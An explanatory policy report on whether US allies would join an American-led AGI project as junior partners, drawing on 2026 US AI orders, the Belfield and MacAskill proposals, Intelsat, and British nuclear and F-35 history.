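# Whether allied governments would accept junior partnership in an American AGI project

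## What junior partnership would mean and what the alternatives are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. Several American companies are trying to build it. If the United States government took charge of that effort, its allies could join as junior partners with a minority share, build their own systems, pool their resources without the United States, or keep buying whatever American companies sell. A junior partner would contribute money, sites, equipment or people and have defined rights in the project, while the United States would keep the deciding vote. Washington has not publicly offered any ally such a partnership, so the evidence on how allies would answer is indirect. It comes from what they did when the United States led a weapons programme, restricted an AI export or sold them a cloud service.

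A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Developers train and run it on compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. A customer who uses the model over the internet does not have the weights, and the supplier can end the service. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A country that has downloaded such an open-weight model keeps its copy whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides.

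### Who builds frontier AI in the United States

The federal government has so far left private companies in charge of developing frontier models. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four layers of control over these models: internal monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

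The executive order that Trump signed the same day made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, but the federal term now covers AI of any kind. A "Super Intelligence" programme at an American agency may therefore have nothing to do with AGI.

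Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on keeping the American lead. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its members: Clayton as head, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and are to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The groups to be consulted do not include foreign governments, and the reported terms of the accord and the renaming order give allies no seat or right of access.

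An earlier order comes closer to what allies care about, because it concerns who sees a new model first. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a model of advanced cyber capability before they release it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. An allied ministry or power company could in principle be one of these partners, but the order does not define the term or mention allies. The users it names for such models are federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. Under a standard clause, the order also gives nobody a right enforceable against the United States. An ally that wanted an access guarantee, meaning a commitment that Washington will not cut off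 its use of American models, chips or services except on agreed conditions, would therefore need a treaty or a contract.

### The nearest thing to a project an ally could join

One federal AI programme, the Genesis Mission, does have a foreign member. Trump launched it in November 2025 under the Department of Energy, and in the founding order he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). The department is to join federal supercomputers and scientific datasets into one platform, train scientific models on it and use AI agents to run research, which is a narrower task than the comparison suggests. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) described the aim as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. The frontier developers take part as suppliers and collaborators, but they have not handed their own frontier models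 over to the state. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as partners. In October 2026, technology companies put $2.4 billion of AI tools and compute credits into the mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

The founding order's only line on other countries is an instruction to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration. Japan took up one such opportunity in June 2026. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) describes plans for each government to invest $500 million over five years, provided that legislatures approve the money. Eleven joint teams would link twelve American national laboratories with twelve Japanese research institutions,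 and would use American supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku machine. FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026) reports that each country's researchers get the same permissions as the other's own, and that the sums include computing, data, facilities and expertise as well as cash. On the day of signing, the two governments were still discussing how to handle and share important data. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, said that further partners would be "strong allies" committed to democratic values.

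So at least one ally, Japan, will pay into an American-led AI programme, at least when the subject is fusion, materials and particle physics. Joint working groups settle the scope of the shared projects, but neither account mentions Japan having a vote on the mission itself, whose stated goal remains the productivity of American science. The case is weak evidence of what Japan would accept if the product were AGI.

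*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a "US National Project" in which the government races to develop advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. It contrasts this with a "Light-Touch" world of private development and limited intervention, which Barnett and Scher considered close to the world of May 2025. The accord of September 2026 fits the Light-Touch description well. Barnett and Scher doubt that a Light-Touch world can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes militarily and economically important. They list how a national project could bring in foreign AI projects as an open research question. Haydn Belfield and William MacAskill have each proposed a design that gives allies a share.

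### A scale of inclusion

"Inclusion" can mean anything from a subscription to a veto. The table sets out five forms of it, from the loosest to the closest.

| Form of inclusion | What the ally has | What the American side can still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Customer access | The right to use a model as a buyer | Raise the price, hold back the newest model, end the service |
| Early or privileged access | Use of a model before general release, or of a version not on general sale | Decide who qualifies, and drop them later |
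| Hosting of compute | Data centres on its territory, under its law and on its power grid | Decide which models run there and who may use them |
| Paid membership with minority votes | Seats, votes and access rights written into a founding agreement | Win any decision that goes to an ordinary vote |
| Shared control | A veto over agreed matters such as training, release or military use, and perhaps its own copy of the weights | Nothing, within those matters |

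Hosting data centers is hard to place in this order. A host government has more leverage than an ordinary buyer because it can cut the electricity or, in an extreme case, seize the machines. But it may have no right to use the models running on its soil, and having the chips without the model weights would not give it a frontier model. Japan's role in the Genesis Mission is also mixed, since it includes payment and reciprocal access for researchers but no published voting rights.

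Strictly speaking, junior partnership begins at paid membership. Buying access as a customer does not count, however large the contract or friendly the supplier. A customer has no share in the weights, has no say in what the developer trains next, and can lose the service through a decision it had no part in, as foreign users of American models learned in June 2026.

The distinction matters because most of the evidence about allies concerns access, which can mislead about whether they would accept membership. A government buying a service can split its orders among several suppliers and leave when a contract ends, so it might readily buy American AI but refuse to pay billions into a project it cannot steer. A government that resents its exposure as a customer might want membership because a member at least has written rights.

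### The alternatives

Most of the countries in question are middle powers, meaning here economically or technologically significant states other than the United States and China. A middle power that builds AGI alone makes every decision itself and pays the full cost. It gains strategic autonomy, the ability to act without another state's permission or supplies. That autonomy is only partial if its data centres run on imported American chips, because the US government can apply export controls (legal restrictions on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals) to chips as well as models.

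In a pooled effort, several allies run a joint project without American leadership. Each country pays less than it would alone but also has less control, because it must bargain with the others over sites, contracts and access. For a small state, the result may be another junior partnership, with France or Japan holding the largest share instead of the United States.

The cheapest option is to remain a customer and keep a backup, such as a second supplier or an open-weight model run in a national data centre. Governments can also combine options. A government that funds a national model can buy American services in the meantime, and use its model as a bargaining chip if it is offered membership.

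### Two ideas from the study of alliances

James Morrow's "Alliances and Asymmetry" (1991) argues that a weak state accepts a subordinate place in an alliance with a strong one because it can trade autonomy for security. In his model, every state wants both. Security is the ability to preserve the parts of the status quo that it likes, and autonomy is the ability to change the parts that it does not. A great power has plenty of security and can give some to a small state. In return, the small state can increase the great power's freedom of action by offering military bases or aligning its foreign policy. Morrow argued that the older explanation of alliances, in which allies combine their armies against a common threat, leaves out this exchange.

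Morrow derived predictions from this and tested them on historical alliances. Asymmetric alliances should be easier to form than alliances of equals and should last longer, and a large shift in either partner's capabilities should make a break more likely, because the old exchange no longer suits both sides. In an AI partnership, the ally would offer sites, electricity, chip-making equipment or matching export controls in exchange for the use of systems it could not build. The prediction about durability is less certain to apply. A state that had let its AI industry decline in exchange for access might have very little to fall back on if it left, whereas a state that leaves a military alliance still has its own army. AGI could also be the kind of shift in capabilities that upsets such bargains, if the leading state needed its partners' contributions less once it had the system.

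Glenn Snyder's "The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics" (1984) describes two fears that allies have about each other, abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment means that the partner leaves the alliance or fails to help when needed. Entrapment means that the partner drags a state into a conflict over interests that the state does not share, or shares only in part. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. Binding itself closely to its partner makes a state less likely to be abandoned but more likely to be entrapped, and keeping its distance has the opposite effect. Snyder thought the balance depended above all on how much each state needs the other. The more dependent state fears abandonment more and will usually bind itself more closely.

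For a US ally, abandonment in AI would mean being cut off from American systems. Entrapment would mean having to follow American policy on China, or sharing in the consequences of uses of AGI that the ally had opposed. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under a US National Project and middling under private development with light regulation. If they are right, an ally that moves from customer to member gains protection against being cut off, but ties itself more closely to the kind of project more likely to lead to war.

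### A simple condition for accepting

A simple formula can express the risk of abandonment more exactly. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real country. Let *A* be the value to the ally of lasting access to American AGI, *C* the value of its position if it joins, becomes dependent and is then cut off, and *I* the value of its best alternative, such as a pooled effort. Let *p* be the probability that access lasts. Assume that *A* > *I* > *C*.

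An ally that joins can expect *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*. Joining beats the alternative when that sum is greater than *I*, which rearranges to:

*p* > (*I* − *C*) / (*A* − *C*)

If *A* = 100, *I* = 40 and *C* = 10, the threshold is 30/90, so the ally should join if it puts the chance of lasting access above one third. If it keeps a fallback, perhaps an open-weight model and the compute to run it, *C* might rise from 10 to 30, and the threshold would drop to 10/70, or one seventh. An ally that puts the chance at one in five would refuse without the fallback and accept with it, even though its opinion of Washington hasn't changed. A fallback can therefore matter as much as trust. Even if maintaining it reduces the value of each year in which access continues by 10 points, *A* falls to 90 and the threshold is still only one sixth.

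National investment can also make an ally harder to recruit. If the same spending improves the alternative as well, so that *C* is 30 and *I* is 60, the threshold rises above its starting level, to 30/70, or about 43 per cent. Whether an ally's own AI programme makes it a more willing partner therefore depends on whether the programme yields a reserve for emergencies or a real substitute.

The formula omits several considerations. The chance *p* depends partly on the ally, since one that supplies something essential to the project is harder to cut off. A cautious government, thinking of its hospitals and armed forces, would want better odds than the formula requires. The formula also omits entrapment and status, though a former great power may find a minority seat humiliating whatever the terms. Domestic politics can rule out a deal that passes the test or force through one that fails it.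 Finally, the formula omits a say in how AGI is used. Even with *p* equal to one, a government could not stop a military use it thought wrong or a release it thought unsafe, and it might give up a great deal for a vote on either.

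## Two detailed proposals and the share they give allies

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, have each written a detailed proposal for including allies in an American-led AGI project. Belfield would have allies share the cost and leave the decisions to Washington. MacAskill would give them votes, a joint veto over the largest decisions and a way to switch off the machines.

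### Shared costs, American decisions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI". Its government members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European Union or NATO members such as France and the Netherlands. Its corporate members would include the leading American AI developers, the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print advanced chips. Together, the members would buy chips, build very large computing clusters and train frontier models with the aim of reaching AGI.

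The main reason to pool money is the expected cost. Belfield projected from past trends that the largest training run of 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts. The investment would be hundreds of billions of dollars, and several governments could share the debt. Belfield added that the case for pooling would be much weaker if developers found cheaper ways to improve their models.

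The members would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance and training one model. If it went well, they would pay for a larger cluster, then decide every year or two whether to pay for another. Eventually chipmakers might sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or only to it, which would push private and national projects to merge into it. An ally that had meant to keep its own frontier programme as insurance would then struggle to get chips for it.

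Belfield compared this partnership with private development and with a purely American government project on seven properties.

| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied project | National project | Private development |
| Security against theft | National project | Allied project | Private development |
| Little racing, peacefulness and low risk of misuse | Allied project | Private development | National project |
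| Feasibility | Private development | National project | Allied project |

The ranks are Belfield's own judgements, and some of them assume that allies would have real influence. He expects an allied project to be safer and harder to misuse partly because it includes several decision-makers, but his account of its governance leaves the United States as the only one. He considers requiring unanimity, giving each state one vote, and weighting votes by contribution, as the International Monetary Fund does. He argues that all three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, and thinks it more likely that the US government would decide after notifying or consulting the others.

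Allies could still object or leave. Belfield thinks the threat of withdrawal would keep the project to policies that most members can accept. That threat is strongest before each new round of investment, while the Americans still need money and chips. It is weaker afterwards, because the clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies, and a departing ally could not take its share home.

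Belfield offers more on access. In one version, users in all member countries would reach the model over the internet from a central service. In another, the project would send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country and monitor them to prevent copying. An ally with the weights and its own compute could keep running the model after a quarrel with the United States, so the choice between these versions could matter more to it than a consultative seat. Belfield's closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, which ranks partners in tiers by how much they pay and puts the United States first.

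### Would allies rather join than build?

Belfield claims that the allies' "strong preference would be to support a US-led project". He cites no polls, official statements or past negotiations, and argues instead that the alternative is worse. Allies could build a project without the United States by combining Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) has since set out a project of this kind. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China, and Belfield doubts that they could replace that protection themselves or get it from Britain or France. He therefore calls the rival project very much a second-best option.

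This argument shows that defying Washington would hurt allies, but not that they want to join. It is also strongest for the East Asian members. Its main weakness is that it compares joining only with building a rival project and leaves out the cheapest option, remaining a customer. An ally might prefer joining to building a rival and still prefer to keep buying.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with Belfield's view of allied leverage. He says the possibility of a rival project would encourage Washington to include allies properly, but if American negotiators believed in the strong preference, they would have little reason to fear a rival. He also wrote in September 2024, before Trump returned to office. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, the US government cut allies off from a leading model in June 2026 as a side effect of a domestic decision. That could make allies keener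 to have a written right of access or less willing to depend on an American promise, and we can't tell which from Belfield's argument.

### The satellite precedent

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Members put in capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions and technical data.

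Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it used the system. The United States began with about 60 per cent, and the founding agreement ensured that its share would never fall below 50.5. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, needed only 8.5 extra points. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but could not block it permanently if those three voted with the United States. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

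European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but gave up the idea because their technology was not good enough. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, however, so the Europeans obtained a promise to renegotiate. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent, took management away from the American company COMSAT after a transition, and allowed regional satellite systems.

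Intelsat is the best evidence behind either proposal, because allied governments agreed to an American majority. But they agreed to it for a limited period, with access to the technology and the prospect of better terms later. MacAskill's draft treaty is also temporary, to be replaced within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. However, MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. If it needed its partners less once it had AGI, they would have less bargaining power, and the promise of a second negotiation would be worth much less than it was in 1964.

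### Equity and votes in MacAskill's project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's proposal and a plain-English draft treaty. MacAskill says his bar for AGI is much higher than some people's. The system must be able to do the work, and do it more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). France, the European Union and Taiwan could join only as non-founding members. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

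The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would divide its equity as follows:

- 52 per cent for the United States
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together
- 10 per cent for countries "in good standing", meaning those that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacks on members
- 23 per cent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals

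Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. For a project of that size, the eight allies would owe $150 billion, or nearly $19 billion each if they split it equally. By comparison, Japan plans to contribute $500 million to the Genesis Mission.

Votes are proportional to equity, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can take them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). Everyone else combined holds 48 per cent of the votes, so no major decision can pass without American support. The founders' requirement protects the allies, because any four of the eight can block a major decision.

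The vote count is less clear. Companies and individuals can own equity but cannot vote with it, and MacAskill does not say whether their shares still count in the total used to calculate the two thirds. Whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes is also unclear, since the draft gives those countries a share of profits but mentions influence only for members. The table shows what happens if companies and individuals buy the whole 23 per cent.

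| Shares in the total | American share of the votes | Can Washington reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52 of 100, or 52% | No |
| All except those of companies and individuals | 52 of 77, or 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders' shares only | 52 of 67, or 77.6% | Yes |

MacAskill's summary gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, which fits the first row. But if the total excluded unsold shares, the United States would also have more than two thirds of the votes when the project opened, before anyone had bought any of the 23 per cent. The allies' only protection would then be the founders' test, which is in the proposal but not in the draft treaty. The draft requires only two thirds of the vote share, so the United States could pass every major decision by itself, including amendments to the treaty.

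Counting all the shares could produce the opposite problem. The nine founders hold 67 of the 100 points, and a two-thirds majority requires 66.67. If nobody else had votes yet, a single ally with an average holding of 1.9 points could block any major decision. The draft doesn't define which shares count, so it could give every ally a veto or give none of them one.

### What the votes would cover

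Under the draft treaty, two thirds of the votes must approve major decisions, which include choosing the developer, limiting the values it trains into the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, excluding a would-be member and enforcing the treaty. The same majority must approve a policy that ties safety measures to the models' capabilities. These decisions matter a great deal to an ally worried about how others will use AGI. Allies could, for example, refuse to let the developer make the system loyal to one country.

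Allies would have less control over their own access. They could veto a deployment, but they could not require the project to supply their hospitals or armed forces. The draft also does not define deployment, so it is open to dispute whether the US government could use an unreleased model inside its own agencies without an allied vote. Allies may fear that use most.

Members would also agree not to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations unless the project approved it and could check that the model would not automate AI research. Such approval is not on the list of major decisions, so by default it would need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold alone. The United States could refuse permission for a British or Japanese model and grant it to an American company that met the same condition. A government that wants to keep a fallback may find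 this clause harder to accept than the American 52 per cent.

### Would the switches and split weights hold?

MacAskill includes two physical safeguards in case Washington seizes the project after it produces AGI. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to shutdown switches for all of them. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require six of the nine to agree.

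He suggests splitting the key with Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method. The key becomes the constant term of a random polynomial of degree five, and each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the polynomial and reveal the key, while five points leave every possible key equally likely. The method is mathematically sound, but it protects a model only in storage. To train or use the model, operators must load its weights onto chips, half of them in the United States. Officials who took over a working data centre might be able to copy the weights unless the chips kept them encrypted. The developer's staff would also still know how to train a replacement. The rule, read literally, is a problem for Washington too, because six allies could unlock the model without American consent.

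MacAskill concedes a more basic obstacle to the switches in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the proposal, where he says the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. In a crisis, the allies could then destroy their half of the computing power, but the American half would keep running. Under the stronger version, it is unclear whether one leader could act alone or several would have to agree. Someone could disconnect any switch in an American building unless it was built into the chips. Using a switch would also end the allies' own access, so they could credibly threaten to use it only to prevent something worse than losing AGI.

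The safeguards would probably make a seizure slower, harder and more visible, which has some value in the early years, but they would not bind a determined United States for long. MacAskill and Hadshar's 2025 paper left open whether any mechanism could enforce commitments on a member with a decisive strategic advantage, and the newer proposal does not show that one could.

Security is a reason to share less with allies. After *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* was posted on a discussion forum, a reader objected that a multinational project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this might be enough to rule out the idea. A reply on the authors' behalf proposed limited membership, strict security rules and sharing only encrypted pieces of the weights. But Intelsat's members had free access to the technical information, which was one of the main reasons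 the 1964 agreement was worth signing. If AGI is too dangerous to share on those terms, junior partners lose that benefit.

### Exclusion as a reason to join

MacAskill gives a long list of reasons why the United States might accept such a project and only a short paragraph on why others would. He argues that if Washington built AGI alone, other countries would have little control over it and little share in its benefits, and at worst they could lose all power over their own future. In the formula from the previous section, exclusion lowers *I*, the value of the ally's best alternative, so a government that expected to be excluded would accept very poor terms. With *A* = 100 and *C* = 10, a fall in *I* from 40 to 15 cuts the required chance of lasting access from one third to about 6 per cent.

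However, MacAskill's own design makes exclusion less likely. A country that stays out but remains in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to models, trade in AI products, a promise that the project will not use AI against its sovereignty, and some free equity. Members would also get votes, a return on investment and the right to buy frontier chips. The chips might persuade Japan or Germany to join, but a small state such as New Zealand could reasonably decide that the benefits offered to non-members were good enough.

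MacAskill also warns against predicting governments' behaviour from what they do today. He argues that if allies could see that AGI was close, they might threaten to withhold chip-making machines, ban their citizens from working on American projects or even attack data centres. This is plausible, but Washington would also value AGI more if it knew AGI was close, and could be less willing to share it. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion (a rapid surge of progress driven by AI itself), but he thinks they are more likely to see AI as something on the scale of electricity or the internet.

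Governments have so far chosen looser forms of cooperation. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind urged leaders of the G7 group of large democracies to form an American-led coalition on AI rules. Canada was receptive, but no binding commitment followed, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to speed up science with AI and widen researchers' access to computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Neither the proposed coalition nor the initiative involves building AGI together. MacAskill himself has become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as part of a line of research that Forethought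 does not currently plan to pursue.

### Shares in a company, or no share at all

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that foreign governments and citizens buy shares in one or more AGI companies, which could be American. This would need no new international organisation. He considers it more practical than an Intelsat for AGI because it relies on existing property law and investors could begin at once. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell.

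Ownership might still bring an ally little influence. Bostrom gives an example in which ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. An investor with 1 per cent of the company in special shares would outvote the holders of the other 99 per cent by about ten to one if their shares were all ordinary. Bostrom would prefer voting rights widely spread, and he suggests that the US government could offer special shares to countries that match its export restrictions. Even so, American regulators could block a product whatever the shareholders wanted. As a last resort, Bostrom suggests, a foreign government could seize the company's data centres on its territory, perhaps alongside a system that lets several parties jointly disable critical chips remotely.

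Some other designs have no American-led project for allies to join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty to restrict AI development. Its executive council would initially consist of the United States and China, with no seat for American allies. The council would set policy and could veto the recommendations of the treaty's technical body. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries would deter one another by being able to destroy each other's compute. An ally would not need a minority share in an American project to reach the frontier, but it would still need chips and some way to protect them.

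## Earlier choices: British nuclear weapons, the F-35 and Japan's next fighter

Several allies have already had to decide whether to take a minor part in an American-led weapons programme. Britain joined the American atomic bomb project in 1943. Eight countries helped pay for the development of the F-35 fighter. In 2022 Japan dropped an American company as the design partner for its next combat aircraft and chose to develop it with Britain and Italy instead. These decisions are better evidence than speeches about AI, because governments spent money on them and had to live with the results.

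### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain started the world's first project to design an atomic bomb in 1941, and American leaders proposed a joint effort later that year. The British thought they were ahead and were slow to respond. By the end of 1942, the American Manhattan Project had far outgrown the British one, and its leaders were reducing the information they shared with London. When Winston Churchill negotiated terms with Franklin Roosevelt in 1943, Britain was asking to join the American project.

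The Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed in secret on 19 August 1943, was generous to a junior partner. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information about it to third parties without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. In return, Britain sent many of its leading bomb scientists to North America and largely gave up a separate wartime effort. It also let the American president decide what commercial use it could make of atomic energy after the war. The Americans still shared selectively, letting British scientists help design the bomb at Los Alamos but keeping them out of the plants that made plutonium.

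The consent clause formally gave Britain a veto over the project's most important decision, whether to use the bomb. The British government never seriously considered refusing, and its representative on the committee agreed in July 1945 to the bomb's use against Japan.

The two countries' interests diverged after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, made it a crime to pass American nuclear weapons information to any foreign country, including Britain. Members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when they passed the act, because Roosevelt had kept it from them. McMahon later told Churchill that the act would have been different if he had seen the agreement. Britain's written rights had lasted three years, and they failed more because only the president had committed to them than because of their wording.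 A presidential promise of access to AGI would have the same weakness. Ratifying the promise as a treaty would help, but a later statute can override a treaty in American domestic law.

On 8 January 1947, a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb alone. They resented the end of cooperation with the United States, feared that the Americans would return to isolationism, and worried about losing Britain's standing as a great power. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had said a few months earlier that the bomb must have a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the programme, thought the decision was close to instinctive for a country that still saw itself as a great power.

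William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. The wartime partnership had left Britain with people who knew how to do the work, and Washington could not take their knowledge back. Britain bargained away much of what else it had gained from the partnership. In January 1948 it gave up the consent clause and its claim to two years' supply of uranium ore from the Belgian Congo in exchange for cooperation on a limited list of technical subjects. Leading members of Congress had found out about the British veto the year before and wanted it gone, and Britain badly needed American economic aid.

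### Did the British bomb win better terms?

Britain returned to partnership with the United States through the Mutual Defence Agreement of 3 July 1958. The agreement allows the two countries to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information, and goes much further than American nuclear agreements with other allies. Congress had made this possible by amending the law to allow the sharing of weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain met that condition, so its own weapons programme legally qualified it for the partnership.

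The timing complicates this account. The 1952 test gained Britain very little, partly because the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device four weeks later. Dwight Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan agreed to seek full cooperation in October 1957, two weeks before Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test. Britain had already tested large weapons that year and presented the tests as a success, so the United States may have been responding to what it expected Britain to achieve.

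Historians also give other causes. The Soviet Union had launched the Sputnik satellite earlier that October, which made Americans keener to pool scientific effort. Both governments wanted to repair the damage from the Suez crisis of 1956, and the United States wanted to base missiles in Britain. Eisenhower thought the McMahon Act had been unfair to Britain. Trust also mattered, since talks on closer cooperation had collapsed in 1950 after Britain arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

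France tested a bomb in 1960 but got no agreement comparable to Britain's, so an independent capability was not enough to secure one. For Britain it was probably necessary, at least under the law that Congress wrote. A national programme can therefore improve the offer an ally receives, even though it can also make that ally harder to recruit.

After 1958 Britain adapted an American warhead design and came to rely on American missiles. This reliance led to a second shock in 1962, when the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt, the missile Britain had planned to buy for its bombers. Macmillan obtained Polaris submarine missiles instead. Britain agreed to assign them to NATO except when its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. Britain has depended on American missiles ever since, but it builds its own submarines and warheads, and a British prime minister can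 order a launch without American permission.

A looser arrangement, Project E, had worked less well. From the late 1950s, the United States supplied nuclear bombs for British aircraft until Britain had enough of its own. American personnel kept custody of the bombs, which made it hard for the Royal Air Force to disperse its bombers in a crisis, and it phased the American bombs out of its strategic force in the 1960s. For the weapons it cared about most, Britain would depend on the United States for supply but not for permission to fire. An AGI project that gave allies their own copy of the weights would resemble the Polaris deal, while one that ran everything from American data centres would be closer to Project E.

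### What partners bought in the F-35

The F-35 programme sorted its eight foreign partners into three levels. In 2003, American congressional auditors reported what each partner had promised to contribute to the development phase, then expected to cost about $33 billion.

| Level | Partners | Promised contribution | Share of expected development cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United Kingdom | About $2.1 billion | 6.2% |
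| 2 | Italy and the Netherlands | About $1.0 billion and $0.8 billion | 5.5% together |
| 3 | Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Canada | Roughly $100 million to $175 million each | About 2% together |

These sums are small beside the one usually quoted for the F-35 programme. Belfield gives the "initial R&D cost" as $400 billion and compares it with the cost of a data centre cluster for a very large AI training run. But the auditors' figures for the programme's 2012 baseline put development at about $55 billion, and nearly all the rest of the $396 billion total was for buying aircraft for the American armed forces. The foreign partners had promised about $4.5 billion. MacAskill's project would ask eight allies for $150 billion, more than 30 times as much before adjusting for inflation. The F-35 shows that allies will pay for a junior place, but it gives little evidence of whether they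 would pay that much.

According to Belfield, a partner's level affected how much technology it received, which subcontracts its companies could bid for and when it got its aircraft. Britain helped set the requirements and had more staff in the programme office than lower-level partners. No level guaranteed a share of the work, because companies had to compete for contracts. British industry still did well, and makes about 15 per cent of each aircraft by value.

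The partners gave up much of their freedom to change the F-35 in exchange for an advanced aircraft that none of them could have afforded to develop alone. The aircraft needs regular software updates and files of threat data, which its sensors use to identify enemy radars and missiles. Partners also draw spare parts from a common pool that the Pentagon manages.

In 2006 Paul Drayson, Britain's minister for defence procurement, told American senators that Britain would not buy the F-35 unless it received the technology to operate and upgrade it independently. In May, George W. Bush and Tony Blair announced that Britain would have "operational sovereignty" over its jets, and in December Drayson signed Britain up to the programme's next phase. Three years later an American programme official said that no partner would get the source code. Britain instead prepares its own threat data at a laboratory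 it shares with Australia on an American air base in Florida.

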